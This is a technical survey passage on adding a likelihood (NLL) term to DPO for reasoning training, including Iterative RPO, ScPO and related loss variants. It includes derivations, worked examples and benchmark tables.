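*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tested SFT loss weights from 0.01 to 0.5 and got the best results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, with 0.03. It stopped at 0.5 because the weighted SFT loss was then about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training, and the SFT loss was meant to regularize training without dominating it. Since the DPO loss starts at 0.693, this implies an NLL of about 0.693 ÷ 0.5 = 1.4, which is plausible as an average per token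 but far too small for a whole chat response. The code therefore probably divides the NLL by response length, although the paper's formula does not. Losses of equal size can still affect training differently, because the updates depend on their gradients.

### Whose solutions the term imitates

DPO only requires the chosen solution to be better than the rejected one. Adding an NLL term also trains the model to reproduce the chosen solution, so that solution's source and quality matter more.

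Pang and colleagues sample most chosen solutions from the model itself. For GSM8K, they add the human-written solution to the correct set so that every problem has at least one. The model's own solutions are already fairly likely, so the likelihood term has a small effect on them. Text from elsewhere usually has a higher NLL, so the effect is larger. For example, a token with a probability of 0.5 has an NLL of 0.693, compared with 0.105 for a token with a probability of 0.9. Pang and colleagues caution that it is unclear whether the term is necessary when the solutions come from other models, and later work on online training found no benefit from it.

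Checking solutions against an answer key can also miss bad reasoning. For the cookie problem, a model might write 8 × 12 = 98 and then 98 ÷ 16 = 6. The final answer is correct, so this can become the chosen solution, and the NLL term then makes the false multiplication more likely. Plain DPO has a milder form of this fault, since it favors 98 only relative to what the rejected solution contains.

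This risk is greater for multiple-choice questions. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that lucky guesses may add a lot of noise to their ARC-Challenge data, but accuracy still improved. This shows that the method tolerates some flawed reasoning, but not that the resulting reasoning is sound, because the test also checks only the final answer.

Developers can filter solutions before training on them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) describes training reward models on final answers and on individual steps, then using them to remove solutions with incorrect intermediate steps from the fine-tuning data. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (NVIDIA, 2024) describes using a reward model to select pairs with a high-quality chosen response when no ground truth is available.

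### Why running SFT first is different

Many developers run SFT on the chosen responses before DPO. This applies the same two losses in sequence, whereas an NLL term added to the DPO loss applies at every update. SFT beforehand does not keep the chosen responses' probabilities from falling during DPO, because the reference model is normally a copy of the model after SFT, and DPO measures all changes from that new level. If SFT raises a correct solution's log-probability from −20 to −15, it can fall back to −20 during DPO without increasing the loss, provided that the wrong solution's log-probability falls by more than 5.

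SFT may even make displacement more likely. *From r to Q* (2024) found that the implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected responses fell when DPO followed SFT. Without SFT, the chosen responses' rewards stayed above zero. The KL argument from the previous section explains this, because SFT makes the chosen responses typical samples from the reference model.

The results of Pang and colleagues fit this account. Under plain DPO, chosen log-probabilities fell more when training began from an SFT model. With the NLL term, one round of training reached the same accuracy with or without SFT beforehand. SFT and the NLL term can also be combined, as in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, which starts DPO from an SFT model, uses that model as the reference and adds the term.

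### The term as protection against over-optimization

Liu and colleagues derive the same loss while addressing a different problem, over-optimization. A finite set of comparisons provides little information about responses unlike those in the data, so a reward fitted to it may be far too high for some of them. A model trained to maximize that reward will drift toward those responses.

A small example has three responses, *a*, *b* and *c*, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. In the only recorded comparison, *a* is preferred to *b*. Any model that never produces *b* minimizes the DPO loss, including one that produces *c*, the worst response, half the time. With $-\log \pi(a)$ added to the loss, only a model that always produces *a* minimizes it.

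The general argument is a game against an adversary. The model tries to maximize its reward, while the adversary picks the reward function that makes it look worst, subject to a penalty for contradicting the recorded preferences:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{r}\;\Bigl\{\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(r) + \eta\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{base}})\bigr] - \eta\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Bigr\}.$$

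Here $y$ comes from the model, $y_{\text{base}}$ comes from a baseline such as the chosen responses, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on the recorded comparisons, and $\eta$ sets how pessimistic the adversary is. Under certain conditions on the reward functions, the order of the maximum and the minimum does not matter. The best model for a fixed reward is then the reweighted reference model from the derivation of DPO. Substituting it cancels $\beta \log Z(x)$ and leaves

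$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{base}} \mid x)\right].$$

The SFT term follows from pessimism about unfamiliar responses, and $\alpha$ corresponds to $\eta\beta$. The theory requires only that the data cover the baseline, which could also be the initial model's own responses. Liu and colleagues add that for a given pair and margin, $\beta$ changes only the size of the DPO gradient, whereas the SFT term changes the gradient's direction.

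The original game provably yields a model whose shortfall against any competitor well covered by the data shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ comparisons. The proof sets both $\eta$ and $\beta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so $\alpha$ should shrink as $1/N$. Developers instead use fixed values, so the theory supports adding the term but gives little guidance on its size. The theory also only partly fits mathematics. An answer key removes most of the uncertainty about whether a new solution is correct, but DPO on a fixed set of pairs never uses the key to check new solutions.

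Liu and colleagues also tested the method on a model of about 7 billion parameters with general preference data. With a coefficient of 0.2, accuracy on GSM8K was 49.9%, against 45.3% for DPO and 45.4% before preference training. On ARC-Challenge it did no better than DPO, scoring 49.8% against 50.0%.

Two other theoretical arguments are less direct. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that a broad class of losses that depend only on a margin cannot improve a model where it is weak without making it worse where it is already optimal. Adding an NLL term takes the loss out of this class, but that does not prove that the new loss avoids the trade-off. Kyunghyun Cho, in *Fixing DPO but I have a dinner reservation …*, argues that if the pairs came from the current model, the gradient would automatically include a likelihood term for both responses,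 but the derivation appears to have a sign error. With the correct sign, the extra term makes pairs with a high DPO loss less likely, so it does not justify imitating the chosen response.

### DPO-Positive, CPO and ORPO

DPO-Positive, which Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Smaug*, puts the protection inside the DPO loss. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, give it as

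$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\bigl(s(y_w) - s(y_l) - \lambda \max(0, -s(y_w))\bigr).$$

The penalty is zero when the chosen response is at least as likely under the trained model as under the reference model. Below that level, the penalty multiplies the weight on the chosen side by $1 + \lambda$, so $R$ jumps from 1 to 6 at the original setting of $\lambda = 5$.

When the two solutions in a pair differ in only a few tokens, such as two calculations with one different number, DPO can lower the probability of the shared text after the difference. Pal and colleagues' penalty is meant to counter this and takes effect once the preferred solution as a whole has become less likely.

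Two other methods drop the reference model, which saves memory and computation. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) developed Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO) for machine translation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\bigr) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x).$$

Without a reference model, the preference part of the loss depends on which solution is currently more likely. For Solutions A and B, with log-probabilities of −20 and −18, it starts at 0.798 instead of 0.693. It also tends to be higher when the chosen solution is longer, because longer texts usually have lower total probabilities.

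ORPO, by Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), adds a preference penalty to ordinary SFT and so replaces the two stages with one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_w) - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{p(y)}{1 - p(y)}.$$

Here $p(y)$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which removes the direct effect of length. If $p(y)$ is 0.9 for the correct solution and 0.8 for the wrong one, the odds are 9 and 4, and the penalty before weighting is 0.368. Both methods need the likelihood term because they have no reference model to keep the probability of the chosen response from falling.

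### Use in Llama 3 and Nemotron-4

Meta trained Llama 3 with DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ and added an NLL term with a coefficient of 0.2, citing Pang and colleagues. Meta said the term was meant to preserve the desired format and keep the log-probability of chosen responses from falling. It does not specify whether it divided the term by length. Preference responses in the reasoning and tool-use category averaged 130 tokens, and at that length $R$ would start at about 1.03 with the division and at 5 without it.

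Meta also removed special formatting tokens, such as those that end a message, from the DPO loss. These tokens occur in both responses, so the loss raises their probability in one and lowers it in the other. Meta observed that including them could make the model repeat itself at the end of a response or stop abruptly. This matches the account of shared text in the previous section.

Meta's use of the likelihood term is only weak evidence that it helps with mathematics. Reasoning and tool use made up only 5.9% of the preference comparisons, and the report doesn't compare accuracy with and without the term.

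When NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4 with DPO, the likelihood of both responses fell consistently, even when the chosen responses were of high quality. Cho and colleagues list Nemotron-4 among the works that add an NLL loss. NVIDIA then also used Reward-aware Preference Optimization, because DPO keeps widening the margin even when the rejected response is nearly as good. The new loss trains the margin to match the gap between the two responses' reward model scores. With a plain answer key, every correct-incorrect pair has the same gap, so the method would mainly set a target for the margin and would not determine how likely the correct solution should be. NVIDIA abbreviates the method as RPO, which elsewhere stands for Liu and colleagues' Regularized Preference Optimization or Pang and colleagues' reasoning method.

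The term is also easy to use outside large companies. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows it as a single setting, `rpo_alpha`, in the TRL training library.

### Criticisms and newer alternatives

Cho and colleagues argue that DPO with an NLL term is too sensitive to $\alpha$. They plot the loss for a chosen response that starts at a probability of 0.4 and a rejected one that starts at 0.1. With $\alpha$ at 0.01 or 0.1, the loss behaves much like plain DPO. At 1 it behaves as intended, and at 10 it drives the model far from the reference. They also calculate that at $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the NLL term pushes up the chosen response's probability at least ten times as strongly as DPO does. This holds only if the NLL term is not divided by length. Pang and colleagues do divide it by length, so for a 200-token solution their term starts out a tenth as strong as DPO.

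Cho and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model with each loss for 100 epochs on 1% of a chat dataset. The NLL version pushed the probability of chosen responses toward 1 and of rejected responses toward 0. When asked to solve $X^2 + 3 = 12$, the model trained this way produced a long string of meaningless fractions. The plain DPO model moved slightly further from the reference model, with a KL divergence of 372 against 347 for the NLL version, and got stuck repeating one equation. The experiment shows the effects of over-training, but its setup is far from normal use.

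Cho and colleagues' ordinary comparison is more informative. After one epoch on 220,000 reasoning examples, the NLL version scored 26.9% on GSM8K, DPO 27.5% and DPO-Positive 29.0%. Each result comes from a single run with a sampling error of about 1.2 points, so the NLL term made no detectable difference. But Pang and colleagues report 73.1% with the term and 61.8% without it after one round. Their model was 140 times larger and learned mostly from its own solutions, whereas Cho and colleagues used a ready-made dataset and ran SFT first. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results.

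Cho and colleagues propose Bounded-DPO, which limits how much the loss can gain from suppressing the rejected response. In the DPO loss, they replace the model's probability for that response with a mixture,

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l \mid x) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x).$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the mixture cannot fall below half the reference probability. When training on a single pair whose loss falls at every step, the chosen response also provably keeps at least half of its original probability. This guarantee does not extend to training on many pairs, because the average loss can fall while the loss on one pair rises. Bounded-DPO scored 30.0% on GSM8K, the best of the four methods but only one point above DPO-Positive.

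Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, weaken the push on the rejected response by multiplying its implicit reward by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Shift}} = -\log \sigma\bigl(s(y_w) - f\, s(y_l)\bigr).$$

DPO-Shift is closely related to adding an NLL term, because both give the chosen side more weight than the rejected side. For DPO-Shift the ratio is $R = 1/f$, so $f = 0.91$ matches the starting value of 1.1 in the 200-token example. The methods diverge later in training, because under DPO-Shift with a constant $f$ the pushes on the chosen and rejected sides fade together and $R$ stays the same.

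Yang and colleagues prove that one step of DPO-Shift raises the likelihood of the chosen response more than DPO does when the two gradients have a positive inner product, though the margin is usually smaller. The inner product was positive for 71.4% of test pairs in a chat dataset. Yang and colleagues recommend keeping $f$ close to 1 and report better chat results than DPO. The method looks less promising for mathematics, because Yan and colleagues also reduced the weight on rejected solutions and saw almost no change on MATH.

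The table applies these losses to the one-token example, with $\beta = 0.1$.

| Chosen and rejected probability | DPO | DPO + NLL (α = 1) | DPO-Positive (λ = 5) | DPO-Shift (f = 0.9) | Bounded-DPO (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 and 0.30 (start) | 0.693 | 1.897 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.20 and 0.02 | 0.585 | 2.194 | 0.679 | 0.597 | 0.682 |
| 0.30 and 0.02 | 0.567 | 1.771 | 0.567 | 0.579 | 0.662 |
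| 0.60 and 0.06 | 0.585 | 1.096 | 0.585 | 0.592 | 0.635 |

*Lower values are better within each column. Values in different columns are not comparable.*

Only the NLL version scores the fall to 0.20 and 0.02 as worse than not training. DPO-Positive and Bounded-DPO remove most of the gain from that move, and DPO-Shift removes little of it. In the last two rows, DPO, DPO-Positive and DPO-Shift favor leaving the chosen response at 0.30 and suppressing the rejected one, while the NLL version and Bounded-DPO favor doubling the chosen response to 0.60.

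Other methods change which tokens or responses the loss acts on. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the idea behind Meta's masking by leaving the most frequent tokens out of the preference score, on the grounds that they dominate and entangle the gradients. It reports better alignment results for two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. A method like this would need care in mathematics, because digits and operators are also frequent, and two solutions often differ in them.

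*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of vision-language models, focuses on rejected responses that are already unlikely. DPO keeps pushing their probability down until the margin becomes very large. Until then, the factor $\sigma(-\text{margin})$ can stay between 0.01 and 0.2, which is enough to continue the squeezing effect. The paper's method nearly removes this push once a rejected response's average log-probability falls below a set floor. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* also weakens the downward push, using prior knowledge to decide by how much. Unlike the NLL term, neither change makes the loss depend on the absolute probability of the correct solution.

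## Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization

In Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization (Iterative RPO), Pang and colleagues repeatedly generate solutions with the model and train it on them using the DPO loss with an NLL term. The method raised Llama-2-70B-chat's accuracy on GSM8K from 55.6% to 81.6%, far above what plain DPO or SFT reached on the same problems.

### The algorithm

Each round starts from the current model, $M_t$, and ends with a new one, $M_{t+1}$.

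1. **Sample.** $M_t$ writes $N$ solutions to every training problem.
2. **Check.** A program compares each final answer with the key and sorts the solutions into a winning set and a losing set.
3. **Pair.** The program goes through both sets in parallel, taking one solution from each, until it has $K$ pairs. When it reaches the end of a set, it starts again at the top. A problem with an empty set contributes nothing.
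4. **Train.** The new model starts as a copy of $M_t$ and minimizes the DPO loss plus the NLL term on these pairs. $M_t$ itself serves as the reference model.
5. **Repeat.** $M_{t+1}$ writes fresh solutions to the same problems, and the old pairs drop out.

Suppose 22 of 30 solutions to the cookie problem are correct and eight are wrong. With $K = 10$, the ten pairs use ten different correct solutions and all eight wrong ones, with two of the wrong ones used twice.

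Unlike STaR, the loop also trains on wrong solutions, and each round continues from the latest model instead of going back to the original. Pang and colleagues call their method a simpler relative of Self-Rewarding Language Models, in which the model also generates new prompts and scores its own responses. Their method needs neither step because it uses a fixed set of problems with an answer key.

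### Settings and results

For GSM8K, Pang and colleagues used the roughly 7,500 training problems with $N = 30$, $K = 10$, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, which gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round. They capped each round at 5,000 updates of 16 pairs, or about one and a half passes through the data. They sampled at a temperature of 0.8 in the first two rounds and raised it to 1.3 in the last two so that the improved model would still produce enough wrong solutions.

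Every winning set includes the dataset's human-written solution, so a problem that the model fails 30 times still yields ten pairs, all with that solution as the winner. The NLL term therefore trains the model to imitate human text on the hardest problems.

The setup for MATH was similar, with $N = 20$, $K = 15$ and about 75,000 pairs per round. ARC-Challenge has no human-written reasoning, so questions the model never answered correctly were excluded. The table gives test accuracy in percent, based on one answer per problem.

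| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-2-70B-chat) | 55.6 | 12.5 | 77.8 |
| SFT on human solutions | 63.5 | – | – |
| SFT on chosen solutions (one round of STaR) | 65.2 | 16.8 | 79.8 |
| Plain DPO | 61.8 | 12.4 | 82.8 |
| Plain DPO after SFT on chosen solutions | 60.3 | 10.5 | 83.5 |
| Iterative RPO, round 1 | 73.1 | 17.7 | 84.8 |
| Iterative RPO, round 2 | 78.0 | 19.9 | 86.2 |
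| Iterative RPO, round 3 | 81.1 | 20.8 | 86.7 |
| Iterative RPO, round 4 | 81.6 | – | – |

Plain DPO and the first round of Iterative RPO used the same GSM8K pairs, so Iterative RPO's 11.3-point gain over DPO measures the effect of the NLL term. The gain is 5.3 points on MATH and 2.0 on ARC-Challenge. Each ARC-Challenge score has a sampling error of about one point, so the gain there could be mostly noise.

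Plain DPO also did better than SFT on ARC-Challenge, though it did worse on the two mathematics benchmarks. On MATH, running DPO after SFT cut accuracy from 16.8% to 10.5%.

The final GSM8K score of 81.6% matches the figure Pang and colleagues quote for WizardMath and is just below MetaMath's 82.3%. Both of those are Llama-2-70B models trained on additional problems. *SIRI* (2025), a later paper on reinforcement learning, describes predecessors of this kind as achieving "modest gains" on GSM8K. That phrase understates the 26-point rise, though it fits the last round.

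### The log-probability curves

Pang and colleagues suggest that the NLL term may have improved accuracy on GSM8K because it kept chosen solutions from becoming less likely, as they did under plain DPO. The margin between chosen and rejected solutions grew both with and without the term.

The curves for the other two benchmarks, MATH and ARC-Challenge, complicate this explanation. On both, plain DPO left the chosen solutions slightly more likely than before. Accuracy rose by five points on ARC-Challenge but stayed flat on MATH, so a fall in the likelihood of chosen solutions cannot explain plain DPO's failure on MATH. The NLL term still helped there, so it must do more than prevent such a fall. It may teach the model to write correct solutions, which widening the margin between chosen and rejected solutions does not guarantee.

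By contrast, SFT on the chosen solutions raised the probability of the rejected ones almost as much. SFT on the human solutions barely changed the probability of the model's own correct solutions, probably because people word their reasoning differently.

### Why a second round helps

A second round adds new pairs, so its benefit might come just from more data. Pang and colleagues tested this by doubling $K$ in the first round. Accuracy rose from 73.1% to 74.8%, compared with 78.0% after a real second round. Doubling the data for STaR's first round raised its accuracy from 65.2% to 66.9%.

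The number of pairs therefore explains only part of the gain. The control does not isolate the cause of the rest, because a second round both takes its solutions from a better model and uses that model as the new reference.

Replacing the reference model each round lets the trained model move further from its starting point. In the exact solution to the objective behind DPO, one round multiplies the odds of a correct solution by $e^{1/\beta}$, so $T$ rounds multiply them by $e^{T/\beta}$. Leaving the NLL term aside, four rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ have the same ideal solution as one round at $\beta = 0.025$. Real training stops far short of it, but each new reference also resets every margin to zero, which restores the DPO gradient to its initial strength.

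### Why the gains shrink

The four training rounds raised GSM8K accuracy by 17.5, 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5 points. Some slowing is inevitable as accuracy approaches 100%, but each successive round also removed a smaller share of the remaining errors (39%, 18%, 14% and 3%).

One cause is a shortage of wrong solutions. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that 30 samples contain at least one correct and one wrong solution is

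$$1 - p^{30} - (1-p)^{30}.$$

This is 96% for $p = 0.9$, 26% for $p = 0.99$ and 3% for $p = 0.999$. Problems that the model has mastered therefore disappear from the training data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes each round as creating better data for the next, but on ARC-Challenge the number of pairs also fell, from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third.

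A shortage of pairs cannot fully explain the shrinking gains. The number of GSM8K pairs stayed roughly constant, partly because of the higher sampling temperature. On MATH, each round had about 75,000 pairs and the model still failed about four problems in five, yet the gains fell from 5.2 points to 2.2 and then 0.9. Pang and colleagues point to the fixed set of problems, which limits how much the model can learn from solving them repeatedly.

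Later rounds can also lower accuracy. *Mars-PO* (2024), which applies iterative preference training to a system of several models, reports that accuracy generally rose over three rounds but dipped slightly between some of them.

### Limits of the original experiments

Pang and colleagues started every experiment from Llama-2-70B-chat. Their method needs problems with known answers. They never added new problems or reused pairs from earlier rounds, and they did not establish whether pairs from other models need the NLL term.

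The method checks only the final answer and applies the result to the whole solution, so the loss doesn't single out Solution B's second step as the faulty one. Some surveys describe it differently. For example, Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, list it among step-level methods and write that it penalizes incorrect intermediate steps. The phrase "winning vs. losing reasoning steps" in the original abstract makes this mistake easy to make, but the paper assumes that only the final answer can be checked.

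Other researchers have since changed the loop to also evaluate the reasoning. *Assessing LLM Reasoning Steps via Principal Knowledge Grounding* (2025) selects pairs partly by how much of the knowledge needed to answer a question appears in the reasoning. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) resamples pairs of single steps in every round.

### Replacing the answer key with a vote

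*Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) removed the need for known answers. Its method, ScPO, relies on agreement among samples, since correct solutions all reach the same answer, while wrong answers tend to differ because a model can make many different mistakes.

For each problem, the model writes $k$ solutions, and each solution receives one vote for every sample that has the same final answer. A solution with the most votes becomes the chosen response and one with the fewest becomes the rejected response. ScPO keeps the pair only if the winner's votes reach a threshold. It then trains with the loss of Iterative RPO, multiplied by a weight for each pair,

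$$w = \frac{V(y_w) - V(y_l)}{k},$$

where $V$ is the number of votes.

Suppose eight solutions to the cookie problem give the answers 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 5, 5 and 8. A solution ending in 6 is chosen, with five votes, and the one ending in 8 is rejected, with one vote. The pair's weight is $(5-1)/8 = 0.5$. If all eight samples had agreed, there would be no pair.

ScPO can also use problems that the model writes itself, because the problems don't need known answers. If a new problem is unsolvable or badly worded, the votes usually scatter and the threshold removes it.

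Prasad and colleagues tested ScPO on two 8-billion-parameter base models and also ran Iterative RPO with the answer key for comparison. The table shows accuracy in percent after two rounds.

| Training | GSM8K, Llama-3 | MATH, Llama-3 | GSM8K, Llama-3.1 | MATH, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 | 14.5 | 43.1 | 15.7 |
| SFT on majority answers | 56.7 | 17.0 | 52.4 | 15.9 |
| Iterative RPO, pairs ranked by a reward model | 50.1 | 18.1 | 60.0 | 20.7 |
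| Iterative RPO, answer key | 64.3 | 20.3 | 65.5 | 22.9 |
| ScPO, no answer key | 63.9 | 19.7 | 64.2 | 23.2 |
| ScPO, answer key where available | 66.6 | 20.5 | 68.5 | 24.4 |

Voting did about as well as the answer key. The largest gap between them, 1.3 points, is within the sampling error of a single GSM8K score. Combining the key with votes on new, unlabeled problems gave the best result in every column, though the gain was negligible on MATH with Llama-3.

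The fourth row also extends the evidence for Iterative RPO to smaller and newer models. It is not an independent replication, since the two papers share four authors. It also does not test the NLL term, because every preference method in the table includes that term.

A higher vote threshold leaves fewer pairs, but their chosen solutions are more likely to be correct. On MATH, requiring half the votes left 1,800 pairs and gave 17.4% accuracy after one round. A threshold of one tenth left 6,700 pairs, but many chosen solutions were wrong, and accuracy was 15.4%. A threshold of seven tenths left fewer than 700 pairs and gave 14.8%, barely better than no training. The weights added 2.5 points on GSM8K in the first round and about one in the second.

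ScPO has a limit because it trains the model's single answers to match what a vote would have chosen. On GSM8K with Llama-3, single-answer accuracy rose from 61.0% to 63.9% in the second round, while eight-sample voting accuracy fell from 71.5% to 71.1%. A third round added less than half a point to single-answer accuracy. Voting also cannot correct an error that most samples share. If the model usually reads "two dozen" as 20, the wrong answer wins the vote and training reinforces it.

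Prasad and colleagues also applied ScPO to ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles whose solutions are not public. Two rounds of training raised the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 11.6% to 18.1%, about level with the 70-billion-parameter version's 17.2%. The model trained on the test puzzles, without their solutions, so the result does not show how well it would do on unseen ones. Most of the improvement came from easy puzzles, and accuracy on the hard ones rose only from 0.4% to 2.5%.

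*Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024) also trains without a full answer key. It divides 790,000 mathematics problems into parts and trains on a different part, about 160,000 problems, in each round. With a smaller collection, it reuses every problem until accuracy stops improving.

### How many solutions to sample

Drawing more samples per problem finds correct solutions to harder problems, but Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mining or Synthesis?* that it can backfire, because a correct answer that appears only after many failures is more likely to be due to luck.

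Suppose 5% of solutions with faulty reasoning still pass the answer check. If the model reasons correctly on a problem half the time, 52.5% of its solutions pass, and about 5% of those are flawed. If it reasons correctly only 2% of the time, 6.9% pass, and 71% of those are flawed.

Human experts who reviewed solutions that passed the check found the same trend. Among problems that needed two attempts to produce both a passing and a failing solution, 28% of the passing solutions were wrong. The share was 35% for three to four attempts and 49% for five to eight. These rates are far higher than the two in 50 that Wei and colleagues found on GSM8K, though they used a different model and probably easier problems. Two language models used as judges caught far fewer of the errors than the experts did.

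Rao and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with iterative DPO, without an NLL term, using different numbers of samples. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 17.9% before training.

| Samples per problem | Training pairs | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,246 | 21.7 |
| 4 | 9,692 | 21.1 |
| 8 | 13,224 | 20.6 |
| 16 | 16,241 | 20.7 |

Generating eight times as many samples produced three times as many preference pairs, but accuracy fell by about one point. This drop is larger than the reported variation of 0.3 to 0.8 points, so the extra samples seem to have slightly reduced accuracy as well as requiring more compute.

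Lucky answers may not be the only reason, because rare solutions also require larger changes to the model. Raising the success rate on a problem to 90% requires a KL divergence of at least 0.37 if the model starts at one half, and at least 2.7 if it starts at one in 30. Rao and colleagues treat these larger changes as a source of instability. But avoiding hard problems also means leaving out those from which the model has most to learn.

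Their alternative, PACE, draws two samples. If both are wrong, PACE gives the model one of the failed solutions and the correct answer, and has it write a correction. PACE then removes the final answer from the correction and keeps the correction only if the model can recover the right answer from the remaining steps. The correction and the original failed solution form a pair. This method is similar to STaR's hints but adds a check and a rejected solution. PACE reached 22.2% with about a fifth of the compute used for 16 samples, but that is only half a point above ordinary training with two samples.

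It is unclear how far this applies to the 30 samples that Pang and colleagues drew. On GSM8K, they had human solutions for the hardest problems. The NLL term could stabilize training or reinforce solutions that reached the right answer by luck.

### Later uses of the loop

Iterative DPO is appealing partly because it needs much less computation than reinforcement learning. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) study it as an alternative in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*. *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (2025) adds a technique for reusing training data, which the original method did not do. With 8,000 pairs and two days on a single A100 processor, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 47.8% on mathematics benchmarks. Another DPO version of that model scored 46.9%, and a version trained with reinforcement learning scored 45.7%. The differences are small, but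 they show that DPO was competitive with reinforcement learning at this model size.

The choice of pairs can also affect how long a model reasons. *Towards Thinking-Optimal Scaling of Test-Time Compute for LLM Reasoning* (2025) sampled eight solutions per problem from a 32-billion-parameter model that writes long chains of thought, then paired the shortest correct solution with the longest incorrect one. SFT on the short solutions mainly shortened the reasoning, while DPO on the pairs also improved accuracy.

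Outside mathematics, the loop works most directly where a program can check the result:

- *TELLER* (2026) matches entries in tables to the entities they refer to. It keeps the likelihood term, divides the log-probabilities in the margin by response length, and generates new rejected reasoning after each update.
- *MobileIPL* (2025) trains agents that operate phone apps. It scores each attempt by comparing the final action with the correct one, adds an SFT loss to DPO and repeats until performance stops improving.

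*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses up to six rounds of DPO to train a tool that translates a language model's internal activity into text. DPO brought much larger gains than SFT on the chosen texts alone, which helped only marginally.

*LegalDrill* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) departs further from the original by having a stronger model write both responses. The stronger model imitates a typical error of the small model and then corrects it. After SFT on the corrections, the small model trains with plain DPO in rounds. A 1.7-billion-parameter model improved from 79% to 96% on questions about consumer contracts. This shows that the loop can work with another model's text and no NLL term during DPO, but the paper did not test whether adding the term would have helped.

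The clearest later test of $\alpha$ is in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which applies Iterative RPO to a task without correct answers. It trains models to be less inclined to side with users who ask for personal advice. The model simulates the other people involved in a conflict and predicts which responses they would reject. Responses acceptable to everyone become the chosen responses.

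Human advisers endorsed the user's behavior in 52.7% of responses that took a clear stance. After training with plain DPO, Qwen3-8B did so in 80.2%. Adding the likelihood term lowered the rate to 73.1% at $\alpha = 0.25$, 57.3% at 0.5 and 33.2% at 0.8. As $\alpha$ increased, the model also answered more often as if it were one of the people in the story, rising from 0.6% of responses under plain DPO to 12.9% at $\alpha = 0.8$. Some candidate responses had been written from those people's points of view, so a strong likelihood term probably taught the model to copy their voice along with their judgment.

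Repeated rounds also had a different effect than on GSM8K. Endorsement fell from 83.4% after the first round to 70.1% after the second and 45.0% after the third, with no sign of leveling off. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect over-optimization, since acceptance by imagined people is only a proxy for good advice. They therefore tune the number of rounds instead of training until the gains stop.

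## Why a verdict on a whole solution says little about its steps

Iterative RPO judges each solution by its final answer and applies that judgment to every step. A wrong answer shows that a solution contains a mistake, but not where. Working out which steps caused a success or failure is called credit assignment. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes outcome feedback as too sparse to refine intermediate steps.

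Suppose 12 hens each lay five eggs a week. A farmer collects the eggs for four weeks, keeps 48, sells the rest at 3 dollars a dozen and spends 10 dollars on feed. How much money is left? A model writes:

1. 12 × 5 = 60 eggs a week.
2. 60 × 4 = 240 eggs in four weeks.
3. 240 − 48 = 192 eggs to sell.
4. 192 ÷ 12 = 15 dozen.
5. 15 × 3 = 45 dollars.
6. 45 − 10 = 35 dollars.

The right answer is 38 dollars. Steps 1 to 3 are sound, but step 4 is wrong and should give 16 dozen. The calculations in steps 5 and 6 are correct but use a wrong number. Errors in the middle of a solution are common. In *MPBench* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning about text and images, errors are most frequent at step 4.

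### The margin as a sum over steps

The log-probability of a solution is the sum of the log-probabilities of its steps, so the implicit reward also splits into one term per step. If $u_k$ is step $k$ of response $y$, then

$$d_k(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(u_k \mid x, u_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(u_k \mid x, u_{<k})}, \qquad \text{margin} = \sum_k d_k(y_w) - \sum_k d_k(y_l).$$

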